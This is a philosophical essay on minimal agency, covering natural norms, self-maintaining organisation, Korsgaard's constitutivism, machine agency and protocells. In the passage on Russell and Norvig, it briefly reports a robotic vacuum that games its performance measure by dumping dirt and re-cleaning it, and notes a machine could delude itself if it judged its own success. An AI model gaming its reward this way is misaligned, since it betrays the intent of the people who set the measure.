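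A paramecium can function well or badly. According to Vicente's *Burge on representation and biological function*, Burge calls the standard for this a natural norm and holds that it applies whether or not any individual sets it, accepts it or has any attitude towards it. This rules out an agent generating such a standard by adopting it, but not an organism generating one just by being organised as it is, since that takes no attitude either. However, Vicente also reports that Burge adopts the selected-effects account of biological function. On that account, the paramecium's biological norms come from the history of its ancestors, yet Burge still counts it as an agent.

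Burge thinks that some natural norms are not biological. An animal can perceive its surroundings accurately or inaccurately, and he argues that accuracy is a standard separate from biological ones. For example, an animal that runs from predators might often run when there are none. Its perception is wrong each time, but the extra exercise might make it stronger and more agile, which could improve its chances of surviving. Natural selection favours the effects of perception on behaviour, so in his view it never selects accuracy itself.

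Vicente replies with a theory of Fred Dretske's. Suppose a state in an animal's brain tends to occur when the animal's surroundings suddenly change, and this state comes to trigger flight. If fleeing at those moments helps the animal survive, natural selection preserves the state, which acquires two functions: to trigger flight and to indicate sudden changes. It can succeed at one and fail at the other. So Burge is right that an animal that runs too often can be inaccurate without failing biologically, but the standard of accuracy may still be biological, and on either view the animal has not set it.

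A more damaging objection concerns the definition of agency itself. Pollon argues that "central behavioural capacities" cannot be defined in a way that fits Burge's own examples. If they required a central nervous system, for instance, single-celled organisms would lack them. If the phrase is left vague, the definition is compatible with almost any theory of agency, including those Burge rejects, and no observation of an organism could count against it. Pollon concludes that the account is trivial.

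A defender could make it less so by using the test of integration from the discussion of selection, which would give "by the whole organism" a meaning that a biologist could check. Either way, Pollon's objection applies to the part of the definition about the source of behaviour, not to natural norms.

Those norms seriously challenge the own-standards condition. Someone who accepts the condition might ask Burge how a paramecium differs from the radio-controlled clock, given that neither generated its standard. He can answer that people set the clock's standard and nobody set the paramecium's. If that difference is enough, an agent needs standards that are not derived, which is a weaker requirement than generating them.

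### Standards from keeping oneself going

The heat of a candle flame vaporises wax, keeps the vapour hot enough to burn and draws in fresh air. Each of these effects helps keep the flame alight. Mossio and colleagues call this kind of circular dependence organisational closure. A system with closure helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist.

A rock has no standards of its own. Christensen and Bickhard observe that a rock holds together because of bonds that formed when it cooled, and it does no work to maintain them. If you split it, you have two smaller rocks. A living cell has to take in energy and use it for repairs, and if you cut it at an arbitrary point, it will usually die. The cell is precarious, meaning it would stop existing if its own activity stopped. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought purpose enters nature here, because an organism has to act to keep existing.

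On the organisational account, a system has standards of its own because it is precarious, meaning that it must act to continue existing. A cell, for example, ceases to exist if it stops repairing its membrane. Mossio and colleagues conclude that the conditions under which such a system can exist are the norms of its activity.

Rating cells by their repair work is not an arbitrary choice, because that work explains why there is a cell to rate. One could also rate cells by how quickly they fall apart, but that would not explain why they exist.

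Mossio and colleagues require three things to get from norms to the functions of particular parts. The part must help maintain the system's organisation, the organisation must produce and maintain the part, and the system must contain distinct structures that contribute in different ways. A heart qualifies because it helps maintain the body by pumping blood, the body produces and maintains it, and the body has many other organs with different jobs. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function in this sense, because the body does not make it. The parts of a flame have no functions because their contributions all merge into one.

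Swampman is not a problem for this account, since his body needs its heart as much as Davidson's does. The account also explains degrees of failure better than the selected-effects theory does. Christensen and Bickhard compare a monkey whose heart stops with one that is slightly short-sighted. In both monkeys an organ falls short of what it was selected to do, but we can't tell from its selection history how much the failure matters to the monkey now. That depends on which other processes rely on the faulty one. Every process in the body depends on circulation, whereas a short-sighted monkey may get by if it listens harder for predators and watches how its companions react.

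Malfunction is harder to explain. A heart that has stopped pumping no longer helps to maintain the body, so by the first requirement it seems to have lost its function rather than failed to perform it. Mossio and colleagues avoid this result by assigning functions to types of trait within classes of systems. The stopped heart still belongs to a type that pumps in animals of its class. But this makes an organism's standards depend partly on how we classify it, and Mossio and colleagues accept that the classes depend on context. Defining the classes by ancestry would make the account depend on history again, while defining them by averages would conflict with Canguilhem, who denied that an organism is ill simply because it departs from the average of its population.

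Christensen and Bickhard have a better answer. They take the basic failure to be that something the system needs is not happening. When the heart stops, cells don't get the circulating blood they need, whatever the heart's function is. The standard then comes from the individual body. Christensen and Bickhard leave open what it takes for a part to *have* a function, but think selection history may be part of the answer.

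### Reproduction and behaviour that shortens life

Laying eggs does nothing to keep a hen alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs therefore have no function for the individual animal. They suggest that successive generations form a larger self-maintaining system, which produces individual animals and persists because those animals breed. In 2009 they acknowledged that they had no worked-out theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno returned to the subject in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011). Christensen and Bickhard likewise treat a species as a system that generates itself and is held together by reproduction.

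This lets eggs keep their functions, but if the larger system generates the standard of reproduction, a hen that lays no eggs is failing by the lineage's standard and not by one that she generates. That is a problem for anyone who wants an agent's standards to be its own. One could instead say that an organism's standards cover both maintaining and copying itself. Reproduction would then be a standard for the hen, but precariousness would not explain why, because a hen does not stop existing as a result of never breeding.

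Some behaviour reduces an organism's chances of survival. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns and dies soon afterwards. The journey is one of the worst things the fish could do for its self-maintenance. The organisational theorist can again appeal to the lineage, and can similarly account for cells that destroy themselves for the good of the body by treating the whole organism as the larger system.

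A person on hunger strike may be doing exactly what she set out to do, and doing it well, while her body fails. Mossio and colleagues allow that one organism can maintain itself in more than one way. A person who goes blind, for instance, finds new ways to get around and obtain food. But a hunger strike endangers every way of staying alive, and its success does not seem to depend on contributing to some larger biological system. The organisational account may therefore explain the standards of simple organisms without explaining all of ours. If so, it could still be a theory of minimal agency, but it would be wrong to claim that every standard an agent has comes from its need to survive.

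### Whether survival yields an "ought"

David Hume held that no set of statements about what is can yield a conclusion about what ought to be. The organisational account appears to involve such an inference, from the fact that a cell will die without food to the conclusion that a cell which finds none is doing badly.

Barandiaran and Egbert trace the usual answer to Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make something possible. In their example, nobody could communicate through language if everybody lied all the time, so speakers are subject to a norm of telling the truth. Similarly, an organism's norms come from the processes it needs in order to exist.

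But this yields only a conditional. In *Normativity and Judgement*, Papineau (1999) discusses claims such as "you ought to tune your car well, if you want it to go fast". People often leave out the condition, but the advice depends on it, and somebody who does not care about speed can ignore the advice. Similarly, a cell must find food to go on living, but that does not establish whether it ought to go on living. A rock must stay below its melting point to remain a rock, but nobody thinks that a rock fails when it melts.

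Christensen and Bickhard can distinguish the rock from a cell because the rock does nothing to remain a rock, whereas the cell does work to keep itself away from equilibrium with its surroundings. Whether that work succeeds makes a real difference to the world. Their account explains why a cell can try and fail, in a thin sense of "try", but not why existing is better than not existing.

In a separate paper, *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard answers the logical point by arguing that explaining how norms emerge requires implicit definition, which is stronger than abbreviation. If one could define "ought" only as an abbreviation for factual terms, one could always translate it back into them, and nothing normative would remain. An implicit definition instead fixes what a term means through its relations to other terms, as the axioms of geometry do for "point" and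 "line". At most, this shows that norms can arise from facts without violating logic. It does not show that survival is such a norm.

The organisational account does not give a system a reason to stay alive, but a bacterium does not need one. A theory of minimal agency may need only a non-arbitrary measure of success or failure, and the account has a good claim to supply one.

### Standards built into acting

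The moral philosopher Christine Korsgaard wants a standard that has authority over human beings, who ask for reasons. She starts from the idea that some standards, which philosophers call constitutive, belong to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. For example, a house that lets in the rain is a bad house, and anyone who asks why a house should keep out the rain has not understood what a house is.

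According to *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed* (Berdini, 2017), Korsgaard thinks that actions also have a function, which is self-constitution. By acting, a person makes herself into a single agent who is the author of what she does. Suppose someone feels an urge to break a promise. She can step back from the urge and ask whether to act on it, and whatever principle she decides by becomes, in effect, a law she gives herself. If she gave way to each urge as it came, the urges would move her body but no one would be in charge of it. So when her action fails to unify her, it is defective as an action, much as the leaking house is defective as a house.

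Korsgaard hopes to derive morality from this. Fyfe (2023) sets out the argument in *Constructing Our Moral World*. An agent must regard the ends she chooses as good. She cannot find that goodness in the ends themselves, so it must come from her choosing them. She is therefore committed to treating her own choices as a source of value, and if her choices are a source of value, so are everyone else's. Fyfe supports Korsgaard's project but considers the step from one's own choices to everyone's the most problematic. Even if that step fails, an agent might be subject to standards that come from her own agency.

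In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that other animals are agents too, and that their instincts play the part that principles play in us. A cat that stalks a bird is self-determined in the sense that the laws of its own nature govern it, but it cannot examine an instinct and decide whether to follow it. Self-determination in the deeper sense requires choosing the laws that govern one's actions, which only a self-conscious being can do.

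It is therefore doubtful that her animals generate their own standards. An animal's instincts belong to its nature, but natural selection did much to shape them. One could answer this doubt by tying instinct to self-maintenance, which the animal carries out for itself. Fyfe moves in this direction with an argument inspired by Korsgaard that all living organisms are agents because their organisation is directed at itself.

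Berdini doubts that Korsgaard's norms fit even human agency. She considers disorders of agency, and cases in which other people partly determine what someone's action amounts to. She regards both as genuine agency and concludes that meeting Korsgaard's norms seems neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Korsgaard can reply that unity comes in degrees, so a badly divided person still acts, only less well. This reply handles some of the cases in which the norms seem unnecessary, but not those in which they seem insufficient.

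David Enoch raised a more general objection in his 2006 paper "Agency, Shmagency". Even if Korsgaard is right that nothing counts as an action unless it aims at self-constitution, a sceptic can say he is happy to be a "shmagent", who does things very much like acting but without that aim. If Korsgaard tells him that he is not really acting, he can ask why he should want to act. He is like someone who moves chess pieces around because she likes the patterns they make. Perhaps nobody plays chess without aiming at checkmate, but this gives her no reason to aim at it unless she already has a reason to play.

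Ferrero, among others, has replied that agency is not like chess because nobody can stand outside it. The sceptic who asks why he should be an agent is asking for a reason to do something, and only an agent does that. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game is not a reason to play it well. He seems right about the authority of the game's standards. If you were locked in a room and forced to play chess for the rest of your life, you could still wonder why you should care about winning. But you would still lose whenever your opponent checkmated you, whether you cared or not. So acting could have a built-in measure of success even if, as Enoch argues, that measure doesn't give the agent a reason to meet it.

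For minimal agency, the standard only has to exist. Of the accounts discussed here, the organisational account gives the strongest reason to think that a creature as simple as a bacterium generates its own standard, but this standard covers only survival, not everything we count as an organism's success.

| Account | What generates the standard | Does the agent generate it? | Which systems have one |
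|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Natural selection acting on ancestors | No | Organisms with the right history, but not swampman |
| Burge's natural norms | For biological norms, natural selection; accuracy is a separate norm that comes with perception | It need not | Organisms, probably including paramecia; norms of accuracy apply only to those that perceive |
| Organisational account | The system's own work in keeping itself going | Yes for survival; for reproduction, perhaps only the lineage does | Cells and organisms; more doubtfully flames, species and cities. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that ecosystems might qualify |
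| Korsgaard's self-constitution | The nature of action, together with the principles a person chooses | Yes for human beings; doubtful for other animals | Human beings, and other animals through instinct |

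## Selection without standards of its own

Suppose an engineer builds a robot to cross a maze. At each junction, its battery level, its record of dead ends and the grip of its wheels help determine which way it goes. If these factors interact closely enough, the robot selects what it does. Many theorists would still deny that it is an agent, because its goal is the engineer's. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, note that theorists widely define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its internal states towards goals it generates itself.

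One argument for this view has six steps:

1. Whatever acts can succeed or fail at what it does.
2. A system can select what it does without this fixing what would count as success.
3. So selecting is not enough for agency. Some standard must also apply to what the system does.
4. If someone else supplies the standard, the success or failure is theirs.
5. An agent's successes and failures are its own.
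6. So an agent must generate its own standards.

Someone could stop at step 3 and conclude only that an agent needs some standard. The argument does not quite establish that the agent must generate that standard, because steps 4 and 5 show at most that nobody else may supply it. Burge's paramecium could meet that requirement without generating its norms.

### Success, failure and the tremor

Barandiaran and colleagues point out that planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, and they conclude that nobody can deduce norms from universal laws alone. The Earth would still obey these laws if a passing star pulled it out of its orbit, and a bacterium that swims into poison obeys them too. If the bacterium has nonetheless done badly, that must be because of particular facts about it, such as which chemicals it needs and which destroy it.

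Some actions don't seem to have a goal that the agent could fail to reach. People drum their fingers on a table for no reason, and it is hard to say what would count as doing it badly. But the argument needs only a weaker first step, that an agent must be able to succeed or fail in some of what it does.

The tremor of Parkinson's disease comes from the patient but is not governed by any of her body's norms. It shows that being the source of a movement is not enough for agency. It is only weak evidence that selecting actions is not enough, because she does not select the tremor.

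Standards can also apply to the tremor. If the shaking makes her spill hot tea on herself, that is bad for her. If she is holding a tin of paint that needs mixing, the shaking does some good, but it is still not something she does. No standard guides the tremor, however, so the example supports the linking requirement better than it supports either conclusion of the argument.

### The thermostat at the wrong temperature

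The thermostat is a better test of step 2. Suppose someone turns the dial to 20 degrees and the thermostat holds the room at 23. It may be failing to hold the room at 20, or it may be successfully holding the room at 23 with a misprinted dial. The owner can say which temperature she wanted, and the manufacturer can say what the dial was for, but the thermostat would behave the same way in both cases, so its behaviour can't show which description is right.

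In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley grants that a thermostat has a simple kind of flexibility, since it produces different outputs in different conditions to reach the same target. But she argues that, without further context, such dispositions give no sense to the claim that it is mistaken in pursuing one target rather than simply pursuing another.

An ordinary thermostat has no repertoire. Hurley considers a more complex machine, a control system that predicts the results of its own outputs so that it doesn't have to wait for feedback. If the maze robot predicts that one turn of its wheels will carry it ten centimetres but travels only eight, it may correct the model that produced the prediction. Hurley calls such an error a local, technical glitch. It doesn't show that the robot as a whole made a mistake, or that it should have been going that way.

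### Trying again by other means

The robot also has a flexibility that a thermostat lacks, because it can back out of a dead end and take another passage. Hurley thinks this sort of flexibility is central to acting for a reason. She writes that an intentional agent can "try, err, and try again", using different means to reach the same end. She wants to show that animals can have their own reasons without general concepts, and that those reasons may be tied to particular contexts.

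Hurley's evidence includes research on rats that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson discussed in 1993. Rats learn to approach the place where food normally arrives, and they keep approaching it even when doing so prevents the food from coming. But they press a lever less often once pressing it stops producing food. So lever pressing, unlike approaching, depends on whether it works as a means to food.

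Lever pressing is less flexible in another respect. After experimenters made rats associate sugar with nausea, the rats immediately began approaching the food site less, but they did not reduce their lever pressing until they had encountered the sugar again. Hurley concludes that flexibility is not all or nothing.

An animal can also fail without being able to try anything else. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook describes the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, checks inside, and then pulls the caterpillar in as food for her young. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again. She will repeat this dozens of times. The wasp is failing to provide for her young, and she cannot learn that her routine isn't working. An animal can therefore be subject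 to a standard without being able to try other means of meeting it, so minimal agency should not require that ability.

Hurley says the ability does not even guarantee that a standard applies. The robot's behaviour fits the rule "reach the exit", but it also fits "reach the exit unless the battery is nearly flat". If it stops in a passage with its battery nearly flat, it has either broken the first rule or followed the second. This is a version of the rule-following problem that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, and Hurley stresses that it is as hard to solve for people as for animals.

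Hurley's own answer appeals to something outside the system. An animal's evolutionary history gives it functions, so what it usually does can differ from what it is supposed to do. Hurley is inclined to think that flexible control together with such a history is enough for a creature to make mistakes, though she admits she has no conclusive argument. If she is right, her account gives good support to the weaker conclusion and a reason to doubt the stronger one, because she holds that an agent's reasons can be its own even though they are "in part externally constituted".

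### Whose success it is

Step 4 is most convincing when two people want different things from the same machine. The engineer wants the robot to leave the maze quickly. A surveyor borrows it to map the maze, and on its first run it happens to find the exit after covering only a third of the maze. The engineer would call this run a success and the surveyor would call it a failure, and no fact about the robot makes one of them right and the other wrong. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly object that people often call robots agents partly because the robots perform well by criteria that a designer or observer finds useful.

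A university course page, *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, turns this into an argument against all machine agency. A paranoid survivalist called Ted rigs up a gun with strings and pulleys to shoot anyone who opens his door. Later he builds an armed robot that compares faces with a database of friends and adds anyone Ted chats with normally at the door. The robot learns to spare the postman but kills his substitute.

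In both cases the right response is to lock up Ted. We would disable the robot to prevent further deaths, not to punish it. According to the page, anything designed and programmed has only derived agency, and an agent needs original agency, so no machine can be an agent. Training the machine would not give it original agency, because its agency would then derive from whoever gave the rewards and punishments.

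But our reaction to Ted's robot is mostly a judgement about responsibility. Suppose Ted had trained a guard dog instead, and the dog had killed the substitute postman. We would still lock up Ted, and we might put the dog down to protect other people, but no one would conclude that the dog had done nothing. The reply about training would also wrongly imply that children's agency belongs to their parents, who reward and punish them.

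### Inherited standards and programmed people

Most human standards come from evolution, which gave us hunger and a fear of falling, or from other people, who taught us manners. If agents must originate their own standards, there may be very few human agents.

Dennett made a related point about intentionality, the capacity of a mental state to be about something. A common objection to machine thought is that a computer's states have meaning only because a programmer gave it to them, whereas ours have meaning in themselves. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* explains that Dennett did not deny that the computer's intentionality is derived, but argued that human intentionality is derived too. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers dismissed his suggestion that we are survival machines for our genes, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.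 Applied to standards, the argument would be that if a robot's standards are not its own because it was designed, ours are not our own either, because natural selection shaped us.

One can reply that natural selection doesn't want anything. An engineer may be pleased when a robot gets through the maze, but no one except the gazelle could be pleased when it outruns a cheetah, so its success does not belong to someone else. This reply seems right, but it shows only that the gazelle's standards are not derived from someone else's.

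The reply also fails for upbringing, because parents do want things. Suppose a couple teach their daughter to be honest, and at forty she admits to an expensive mistake at work. Her parents supplied the standard and may be proud of her, but the success is hers, so step 4 can't be right as it stands.

A more extreme case comes from the philosopher Susan Wolf, writing about free will and responsibility. She imagined an android that looks and behaves like a human being, but a programmer controls everything it thinks and does, from moment to moment if necessary. Wolf allows that the android might choose its actions, but says it makes those choices only because of its programming. She concludes that it would be irrational to feel resentment or gratitude towards it, and that we should regard it as a mechanic regards a car.

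The course page objects that Wolf has described an android that somebody operates rather than one that somebody has programmed. The operated android is like a remotely controlled submarine. If it plays a prank on you, you can reasonably resent the operator, because the prank is the operator's. A programmed android carries out its instructions without further help. If it were indistinguishable from a person, the page argues, we would have no more reason to treat it as a car than to treat each other as cars. The page's later conclusion about Ted's robot is hard to reconcile with this argument, because that conclusion would disqualify the programmed android however much it resembled a person.

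The distinction between operating and programming is still useful. Imagine that a surgeon secretly gives a woman a passion for gardening while she sleeps. If he then picks the spot for each plant and moves her hands by remote control, he is selecting and she is not acting. But suppose he leaves her alone. The next spring, she wonders whether to put the beans by the wall, decides to do so, and moves them when they wilt. It seems clear that *she* is deciding, even though he gave her the standard she uses.

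Wolf could accept this and still deny that the woman is responsible for her passion. Wolf claims that the android isn't free and responsible "in whatever sense" we assume people are when we resent them or feel grateful to them, and a minimal agent doesn't need to be responsible in that sense.

These cases suggest that where a standard came from matters less than whether it now governs what the system does. Babcock and McShea (2024) argue for a similar position from biology in *Agency as Internal Control*. On their view, goal-directedness comes from fields outside the thing that has the goal. A gradient of sugar in the water around a bacterium would be an example. Being directed at a goal is therefore different from being self-directed. They hold that the degree of agency depends on how many layers of control a system has inside it, so an external source of direction does not undermine agency.

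### Taking over a standard

Defenders of the stronger conclusion can accept much of this. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that social norms may originate partly outside the individual. They add that it is always the individual who internalises these norms, acts on them, and succeeds or fails, with some effect on that individual. A person can make a standard her own after learning it from others, but a standard merely imposed on a system still belongs to whoever imposed it.

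One way to tell the difference is to suppose that whoever supplied the standard changes their mind. If the surveyor decides that she needs only a way out, not a map, the robot's run turns from a failure into a success although nothing about the robot has changed, because its standard still depends on her. The honest woman's standard no longer depends on her parents, so her lies would still be failures even if her parents came to believe that honesty is for fools.

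This suggests revising step 4 to say that success belongs to someone else if the standard applies *only because of* that other person. The argument then no longer implies that people must invent their own standards. It also fits the idea that a system generates a standard when the standard applies because of what the system is or does. The woman's standard of honesty meets this test, since it applies because of how she lives now.

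Without the engineer, it is unclear what would make the robot's stopping with a nearly flat battery a failure to follow one rule rather than a success in following another. The robot would certainly keep turning back at dead ends, and a defender might say that its goal would still be in its memory, but that would leave open which rule it was following. Kripke's problem arises for people too, so this cannot be the whole difference between the robot and the woman.

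The effect of failure may be a better sign of whether a system has standards of its own. If the woman lies, she may lose friends, think less of herself and try to put things right, but nothing goes wrong for the robot if it stays in the maze all night.

An engineer could try to change this by putting the only charger at the exit, so that a robot that stayed in the maze would run out of power. Failure would then affect the robot, but a robot with a flat battery is still intact and someone can carry it to the charger, whereas a starved bacterium has fallen apart. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent's identity must be at stake "at the proper level", but they do not restrict this to metabolism, because they think habits and patterns of brain activity can also form self-sustaining networks. They can therefore say that a lie threatens the woman's identity as an honest person even though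 it does not threaten her life.

The distinction between taking over a standard and having it imposed answers the objection about inherited human standards, but it does not answer Burge. Nobody imposes a paramecium's biological norms on it, and it has not taken them over either. To exclude the paramecium as a counterexample, a defender of the stronger conclusion would have to show that its norms come from its own self-maintenance, or that norms fixed by its ancestors are not enough. The swamp bacterium seems able to do badly despite having no ancestors. This supports the claim that self-maintenance can supply a standard, but it doesn't show that ancestry cannot.

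### Definitions that leave standards out

Some definitions of "agent" do not mention success. Russell and Norvig's definition requires only that one can view a thing as sensing its environment and acting on it. This definition is still in use, and the university lecture notes *Agents* repeat it, citing the 2022 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Russell and Norvig say that, by this definition, one could view a pocket calculator as choosing to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =".

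They do not think this would help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Their book is about designing machines, and the definition lets them describe any machine by its agent function, which assigns an action to every possible history of inputs.

Russell and Norvig mention success only when they define a *rational* agent, which selects whatever action it can expect to maximise a performance measure, given its inputs so far and its built-in knowledge. A designer typically devises the measure, and a bad measure can have strange results. If a robotic vacuum cleaner scores points for the amount of dirt it picks up, it can get a high score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. A better measure would award a point for each clean square of floor at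 each moment.

Russell and Norvig also have a reason not to let the machine judge its own success, which is that it could then achieve perfection by deluding itself. Accordingly, what they call autonomy concerns the machine's knowledge. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt will appear relies less on its designer's knowledge and so has more autonomy, but the designer still sets the measure of its success.

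Okasha's work on biology helps classify such definitions. According to *Concepts of agency in biology*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, he distinguishes the thesis that organisms really have some attributes of agents from the heuristic of treating them as agents because doing so is useful. Russell and Norvig's definition works like the heuristic, so it does not conflict with a claim about what attributes agents must really have.

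A definition can be stricter than theirs and still allow goals from any source. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes that an AI agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals in several steps, and track the state of its surroundings. The goals may be "externally specified or internally generated". Ignoring this difference makes sense for Bent's purpose, which is to help researchers and policymakers compare systems. She uses "agenticness" instead of "agency" to avoid the philosophical weight of that word.

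Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) give the most permissive of these definitions in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in a way geared towards its later interactions. Sorting inputs into categories is enough to count as modelling. A system therefore needs some internal structure and more than one degree of freedom, or independent way its state can vary. They accept that two electrons can count as an agent, and that even one might, because it has both a position and a spin. An atom counts if we regard it as a collection of particles, but not if we regard it as a single unit.

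Barzegar and colleagues hope to use this definition to compare interpretations of quantum mechanics. Several interpretations hold that a quantum state describes a system only in relation to an observer, but disagree about what can be an observer. Some require a subject with personal experiences, whereas Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation allows any physical system. The definition falls between these two positions. Barzegar and colleagues also want to apply it to debates about whether the laws of nature depend partly on those who use them, and about what sort of system can assign probabilities.

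They say that their account includes a minimal notion of normativity, because the agent's model informs what it does next. But this does not provide a measure of success. Even if an electron's earlier interactions affect its later ones, nothing would count as the electron using its information badly.

Barzegar and colleagues expect the objection that their definition is too minimal, and reply that one can add features to describe more complex agents. They criticize Rovelli's notion of agency for being so thin that one may wonder why he distinguishes it from simple interaction. The same objection seems to apply to their single electron.

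## Standards of its own without selection

Unlike an electron, a man under general anaesthetic has a great deal that could go badly for him, but he can't do anything about it. His situation suggests the converse of the argument about the maze robot:

1. A process can go well or badly by a standard that a system generates, even though the system does not select the process.
2. Whatever a system does not select is not one of its actions.
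3. So a process can meet a system's own standard without being one of its actions.
4. There could be a system that generates a standard and never selects anything.
5. Such a system would never act, and something that never acts is not an agent.
6. So generating standards is not enough for agency.

The argument also needs step 4 to show that something could have standards of its own without being an agent at all. Step 3 concerns only single events, and the man on the operating table is an agent as soon as he wakes up.

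### The heart and osmosis

The heart in Butlin's example is subject to a standard but does not generate it, whether the standard comes from the body or from ancestral hearts. The example therefore supports step 1 only if we consider the whole animal. A gazelle's body generates a standard for its heartbeat, but the gazelle does not select each beat.

The rest of the gazelle does affect the heartbeat, but mostly by changing its rate, as when the heart races because a lion has appeared. A heart can go on beating after surgeons have cut its nerves to transplant it, so one organ is enough to produce the beat. Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, similarly distinguishes agential behaviour, which the whole organism causes, from functional behaviour, which is caused by a part of it, usually one that natural selection has shaped.

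The heartbeat is still the animal's own activity in some sense, which makes step 2 harder to accept here. Osmosis avoids this difficulty. Water passes through a cell's membrane towards the side where more sugar or salt is dissolved. This may give the cell the concentration it needs, or it may burst the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues count the standard as the cell's own when the outcome benefits it, but they deny that the cell is the source of the process. Water would also flow into a cellophane bag of syrup. Osmosis supports step 1 well because the cell generates the standard but does nothing to move the water.

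Although a cell makes its own membrane, water passively crossing that membrane is not something the cell does, just as someone who builds a greenhouse does not warm it every time the sun comes out. The cell does work to maintain the membrane. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) describes how the cell adds more unsaturated fats if the membrane begins to harden and more saturated fats if it becomes too loose. If the cell changed its membrane to let in less water, that change might be something the cell did, but the process would no longer be purely passive.

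### The kitten and the patient

The kitten warmed by its mother is also meant to support step 1, since its own body sets the temperature it needs. Rosslenbroich and colleagues object that the kitten is an agent here too, because it likes the warmth, wants to stay, and could run away unless it is very small. They count deciding not to act as a kind of agency, and add that even a cat falling off a roof is acting, because it can turn in the air to land on its feet.

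The objectors are right that an older kitten may be doing something by staying where it is. In this it resembles Frankfurt's coasting driver. But the mother still supplies the heat, just as gravity makes a cat fall even while the cat turns itself over. The objection also does not apply to a newborn kitten that is too weak to leave.

Barandiaran and colleagues mention surgery, which is a better example than their kitten. An anaesthetised patient can neither leave nor decide to stay. Signing a consent form beforehand would be an action, but he may have arrived unconscious. When the surgeon removes the patient's burst appendix, the operation goes well by a standard that the patient's own body generates, but the surgeon selects every cut. This supports step 1 and makes step 2 plausible, since nobody would say that the patient removed his appendix.

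Neither case supports step 4, since each is a single episode in the life of an agent.

### A cell that can only survive or break down

Step 4 requires something simpler than a kitten. The obvious candidate is the bare protocell, which builds and repairs itself but cannot change how it interacts with its surroundings. In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" for this kind of self-production. Varela and Andreas Weber later argued that self-production gives an organism purposes of its own and makes its surroundings matter to it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who later worked with Barandiaran on the three conditions of agency, replied in 2005 that self-production alone is not enough to explain this.

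He argues that self-production is all or nothing. Suppose a protocell needs 10 units of nutrient an hour to repair its membrane as fast as the membrane decays. It falls apart if it gets only 9 for long. It survives on 11 or on 40, but it doesn't produce itself any *more* on 40 than on 11. The protocell is robust, because its supply can fall a long way from 40 before it breaks down, but it does nothing different as the supply falls towards the limit. An observer who knows the limit can see that things are getting worse, but the protocell does not distinguish a fall from a rise.

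Di Paolo concluded that conditions can be better or worse for a cell by degrees only if the cell has adaptivity, the ability to correct a drift towards its limit before it breaks down. Let *m* be the amount by which the cell's nutrient supply exceeds its needs. The bare protocell lasts as long as *m* stays above zero. An adaptive cell also responds to d*m*/d*t*, the rate at which *m* is changing. When *m* is small and falling, the cell might take up nutrient faster or use less of it, so that *m* begins to rise.

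This is a good argument about what it takes to regulate oneself in light of better and worse, but it is less convincing as an argument that graded standards require adaptivity. A protocell on 40 units can survive a much larger drop than one on 11, even though it clearly lacks sensitivity to the difference. Similarly, the sleeper breathing carbon monoxide can be in more or less danger without detecting it.

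Step 4 does not depend on who is right about this. The protocell can succeed by surviving or fail by breaking down, so it has a standard of its own even if that standard has no degrees.

Step 4 seems sound even if a thing that cannot respond to its condition does not fail but merely ends, like a candle flame. A slightly more complex protocell could add unsaturated fats whenever its membrane stiffens, always by the same amount for the same stiffness, and so help keep itself in existence. This cell adapts in one respect, so it has a graded standard and is sensitive to it. But it has no repertoire because, like a thermostat, it always produces the same response to the same input.

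Natural organisms may never have standards of their own without also selecting actions. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that living systems are fragile and constantly need matter and energy from outside, so sooner or later they have to act on their surroundings. This would explain why standards and selection usually occur together in nature, but it doesn't show that one requires the other.

### The robot lawnmower

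Unlike a protocell, a bacterium swims towards what it needs, but Desmond argues that even this may not be agency. Desmond and Huneman's earlier essay, *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, described an organism's agency as its capacity to react to environmental changes in goal-driven ways. Desmond now argues that defining agency by goals fails to distinguish it from biological function.

Desmond writes an animal's behaviour as B = f(Γ), where Γ is everything the animal senses and B is what it does. The function f can be complicated and might, for example, compare the animal's position with a goal and correct any error. But natural selection may explain why the animal has that function. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr described migrating birds as acting purposefully because they have been "programmed". If that is right, Desmond says, natural selection has "pre-decided" what the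 bird will do, though he stresses that this is a metaphor. In his view, the bird then causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does, because the true cause in both cases is whatever designed the system.

Desmond considers two ways to save the definition. The first is to suppose that f is not computable, meaning that no set of step-by-step commands could produce the behaviour. He cites a mathematical result that no general procedure can solve every problem of a certain kind involving decisions under incomplete information. But an animal does not have to solve every such problem. It could follow a simple procedure that usually works well enough, so the result does not show that any animal's behaviour is not computable.

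The second way is to restrict agency to behaviour that succeeds in new environments, since natural selection cannot have shaped a response to conditions that no ancestor met. Desmond allows that this might work, but objects that novelty would then distinguish agents from other things, and the definition would lose the simplicity that made goals attractive.

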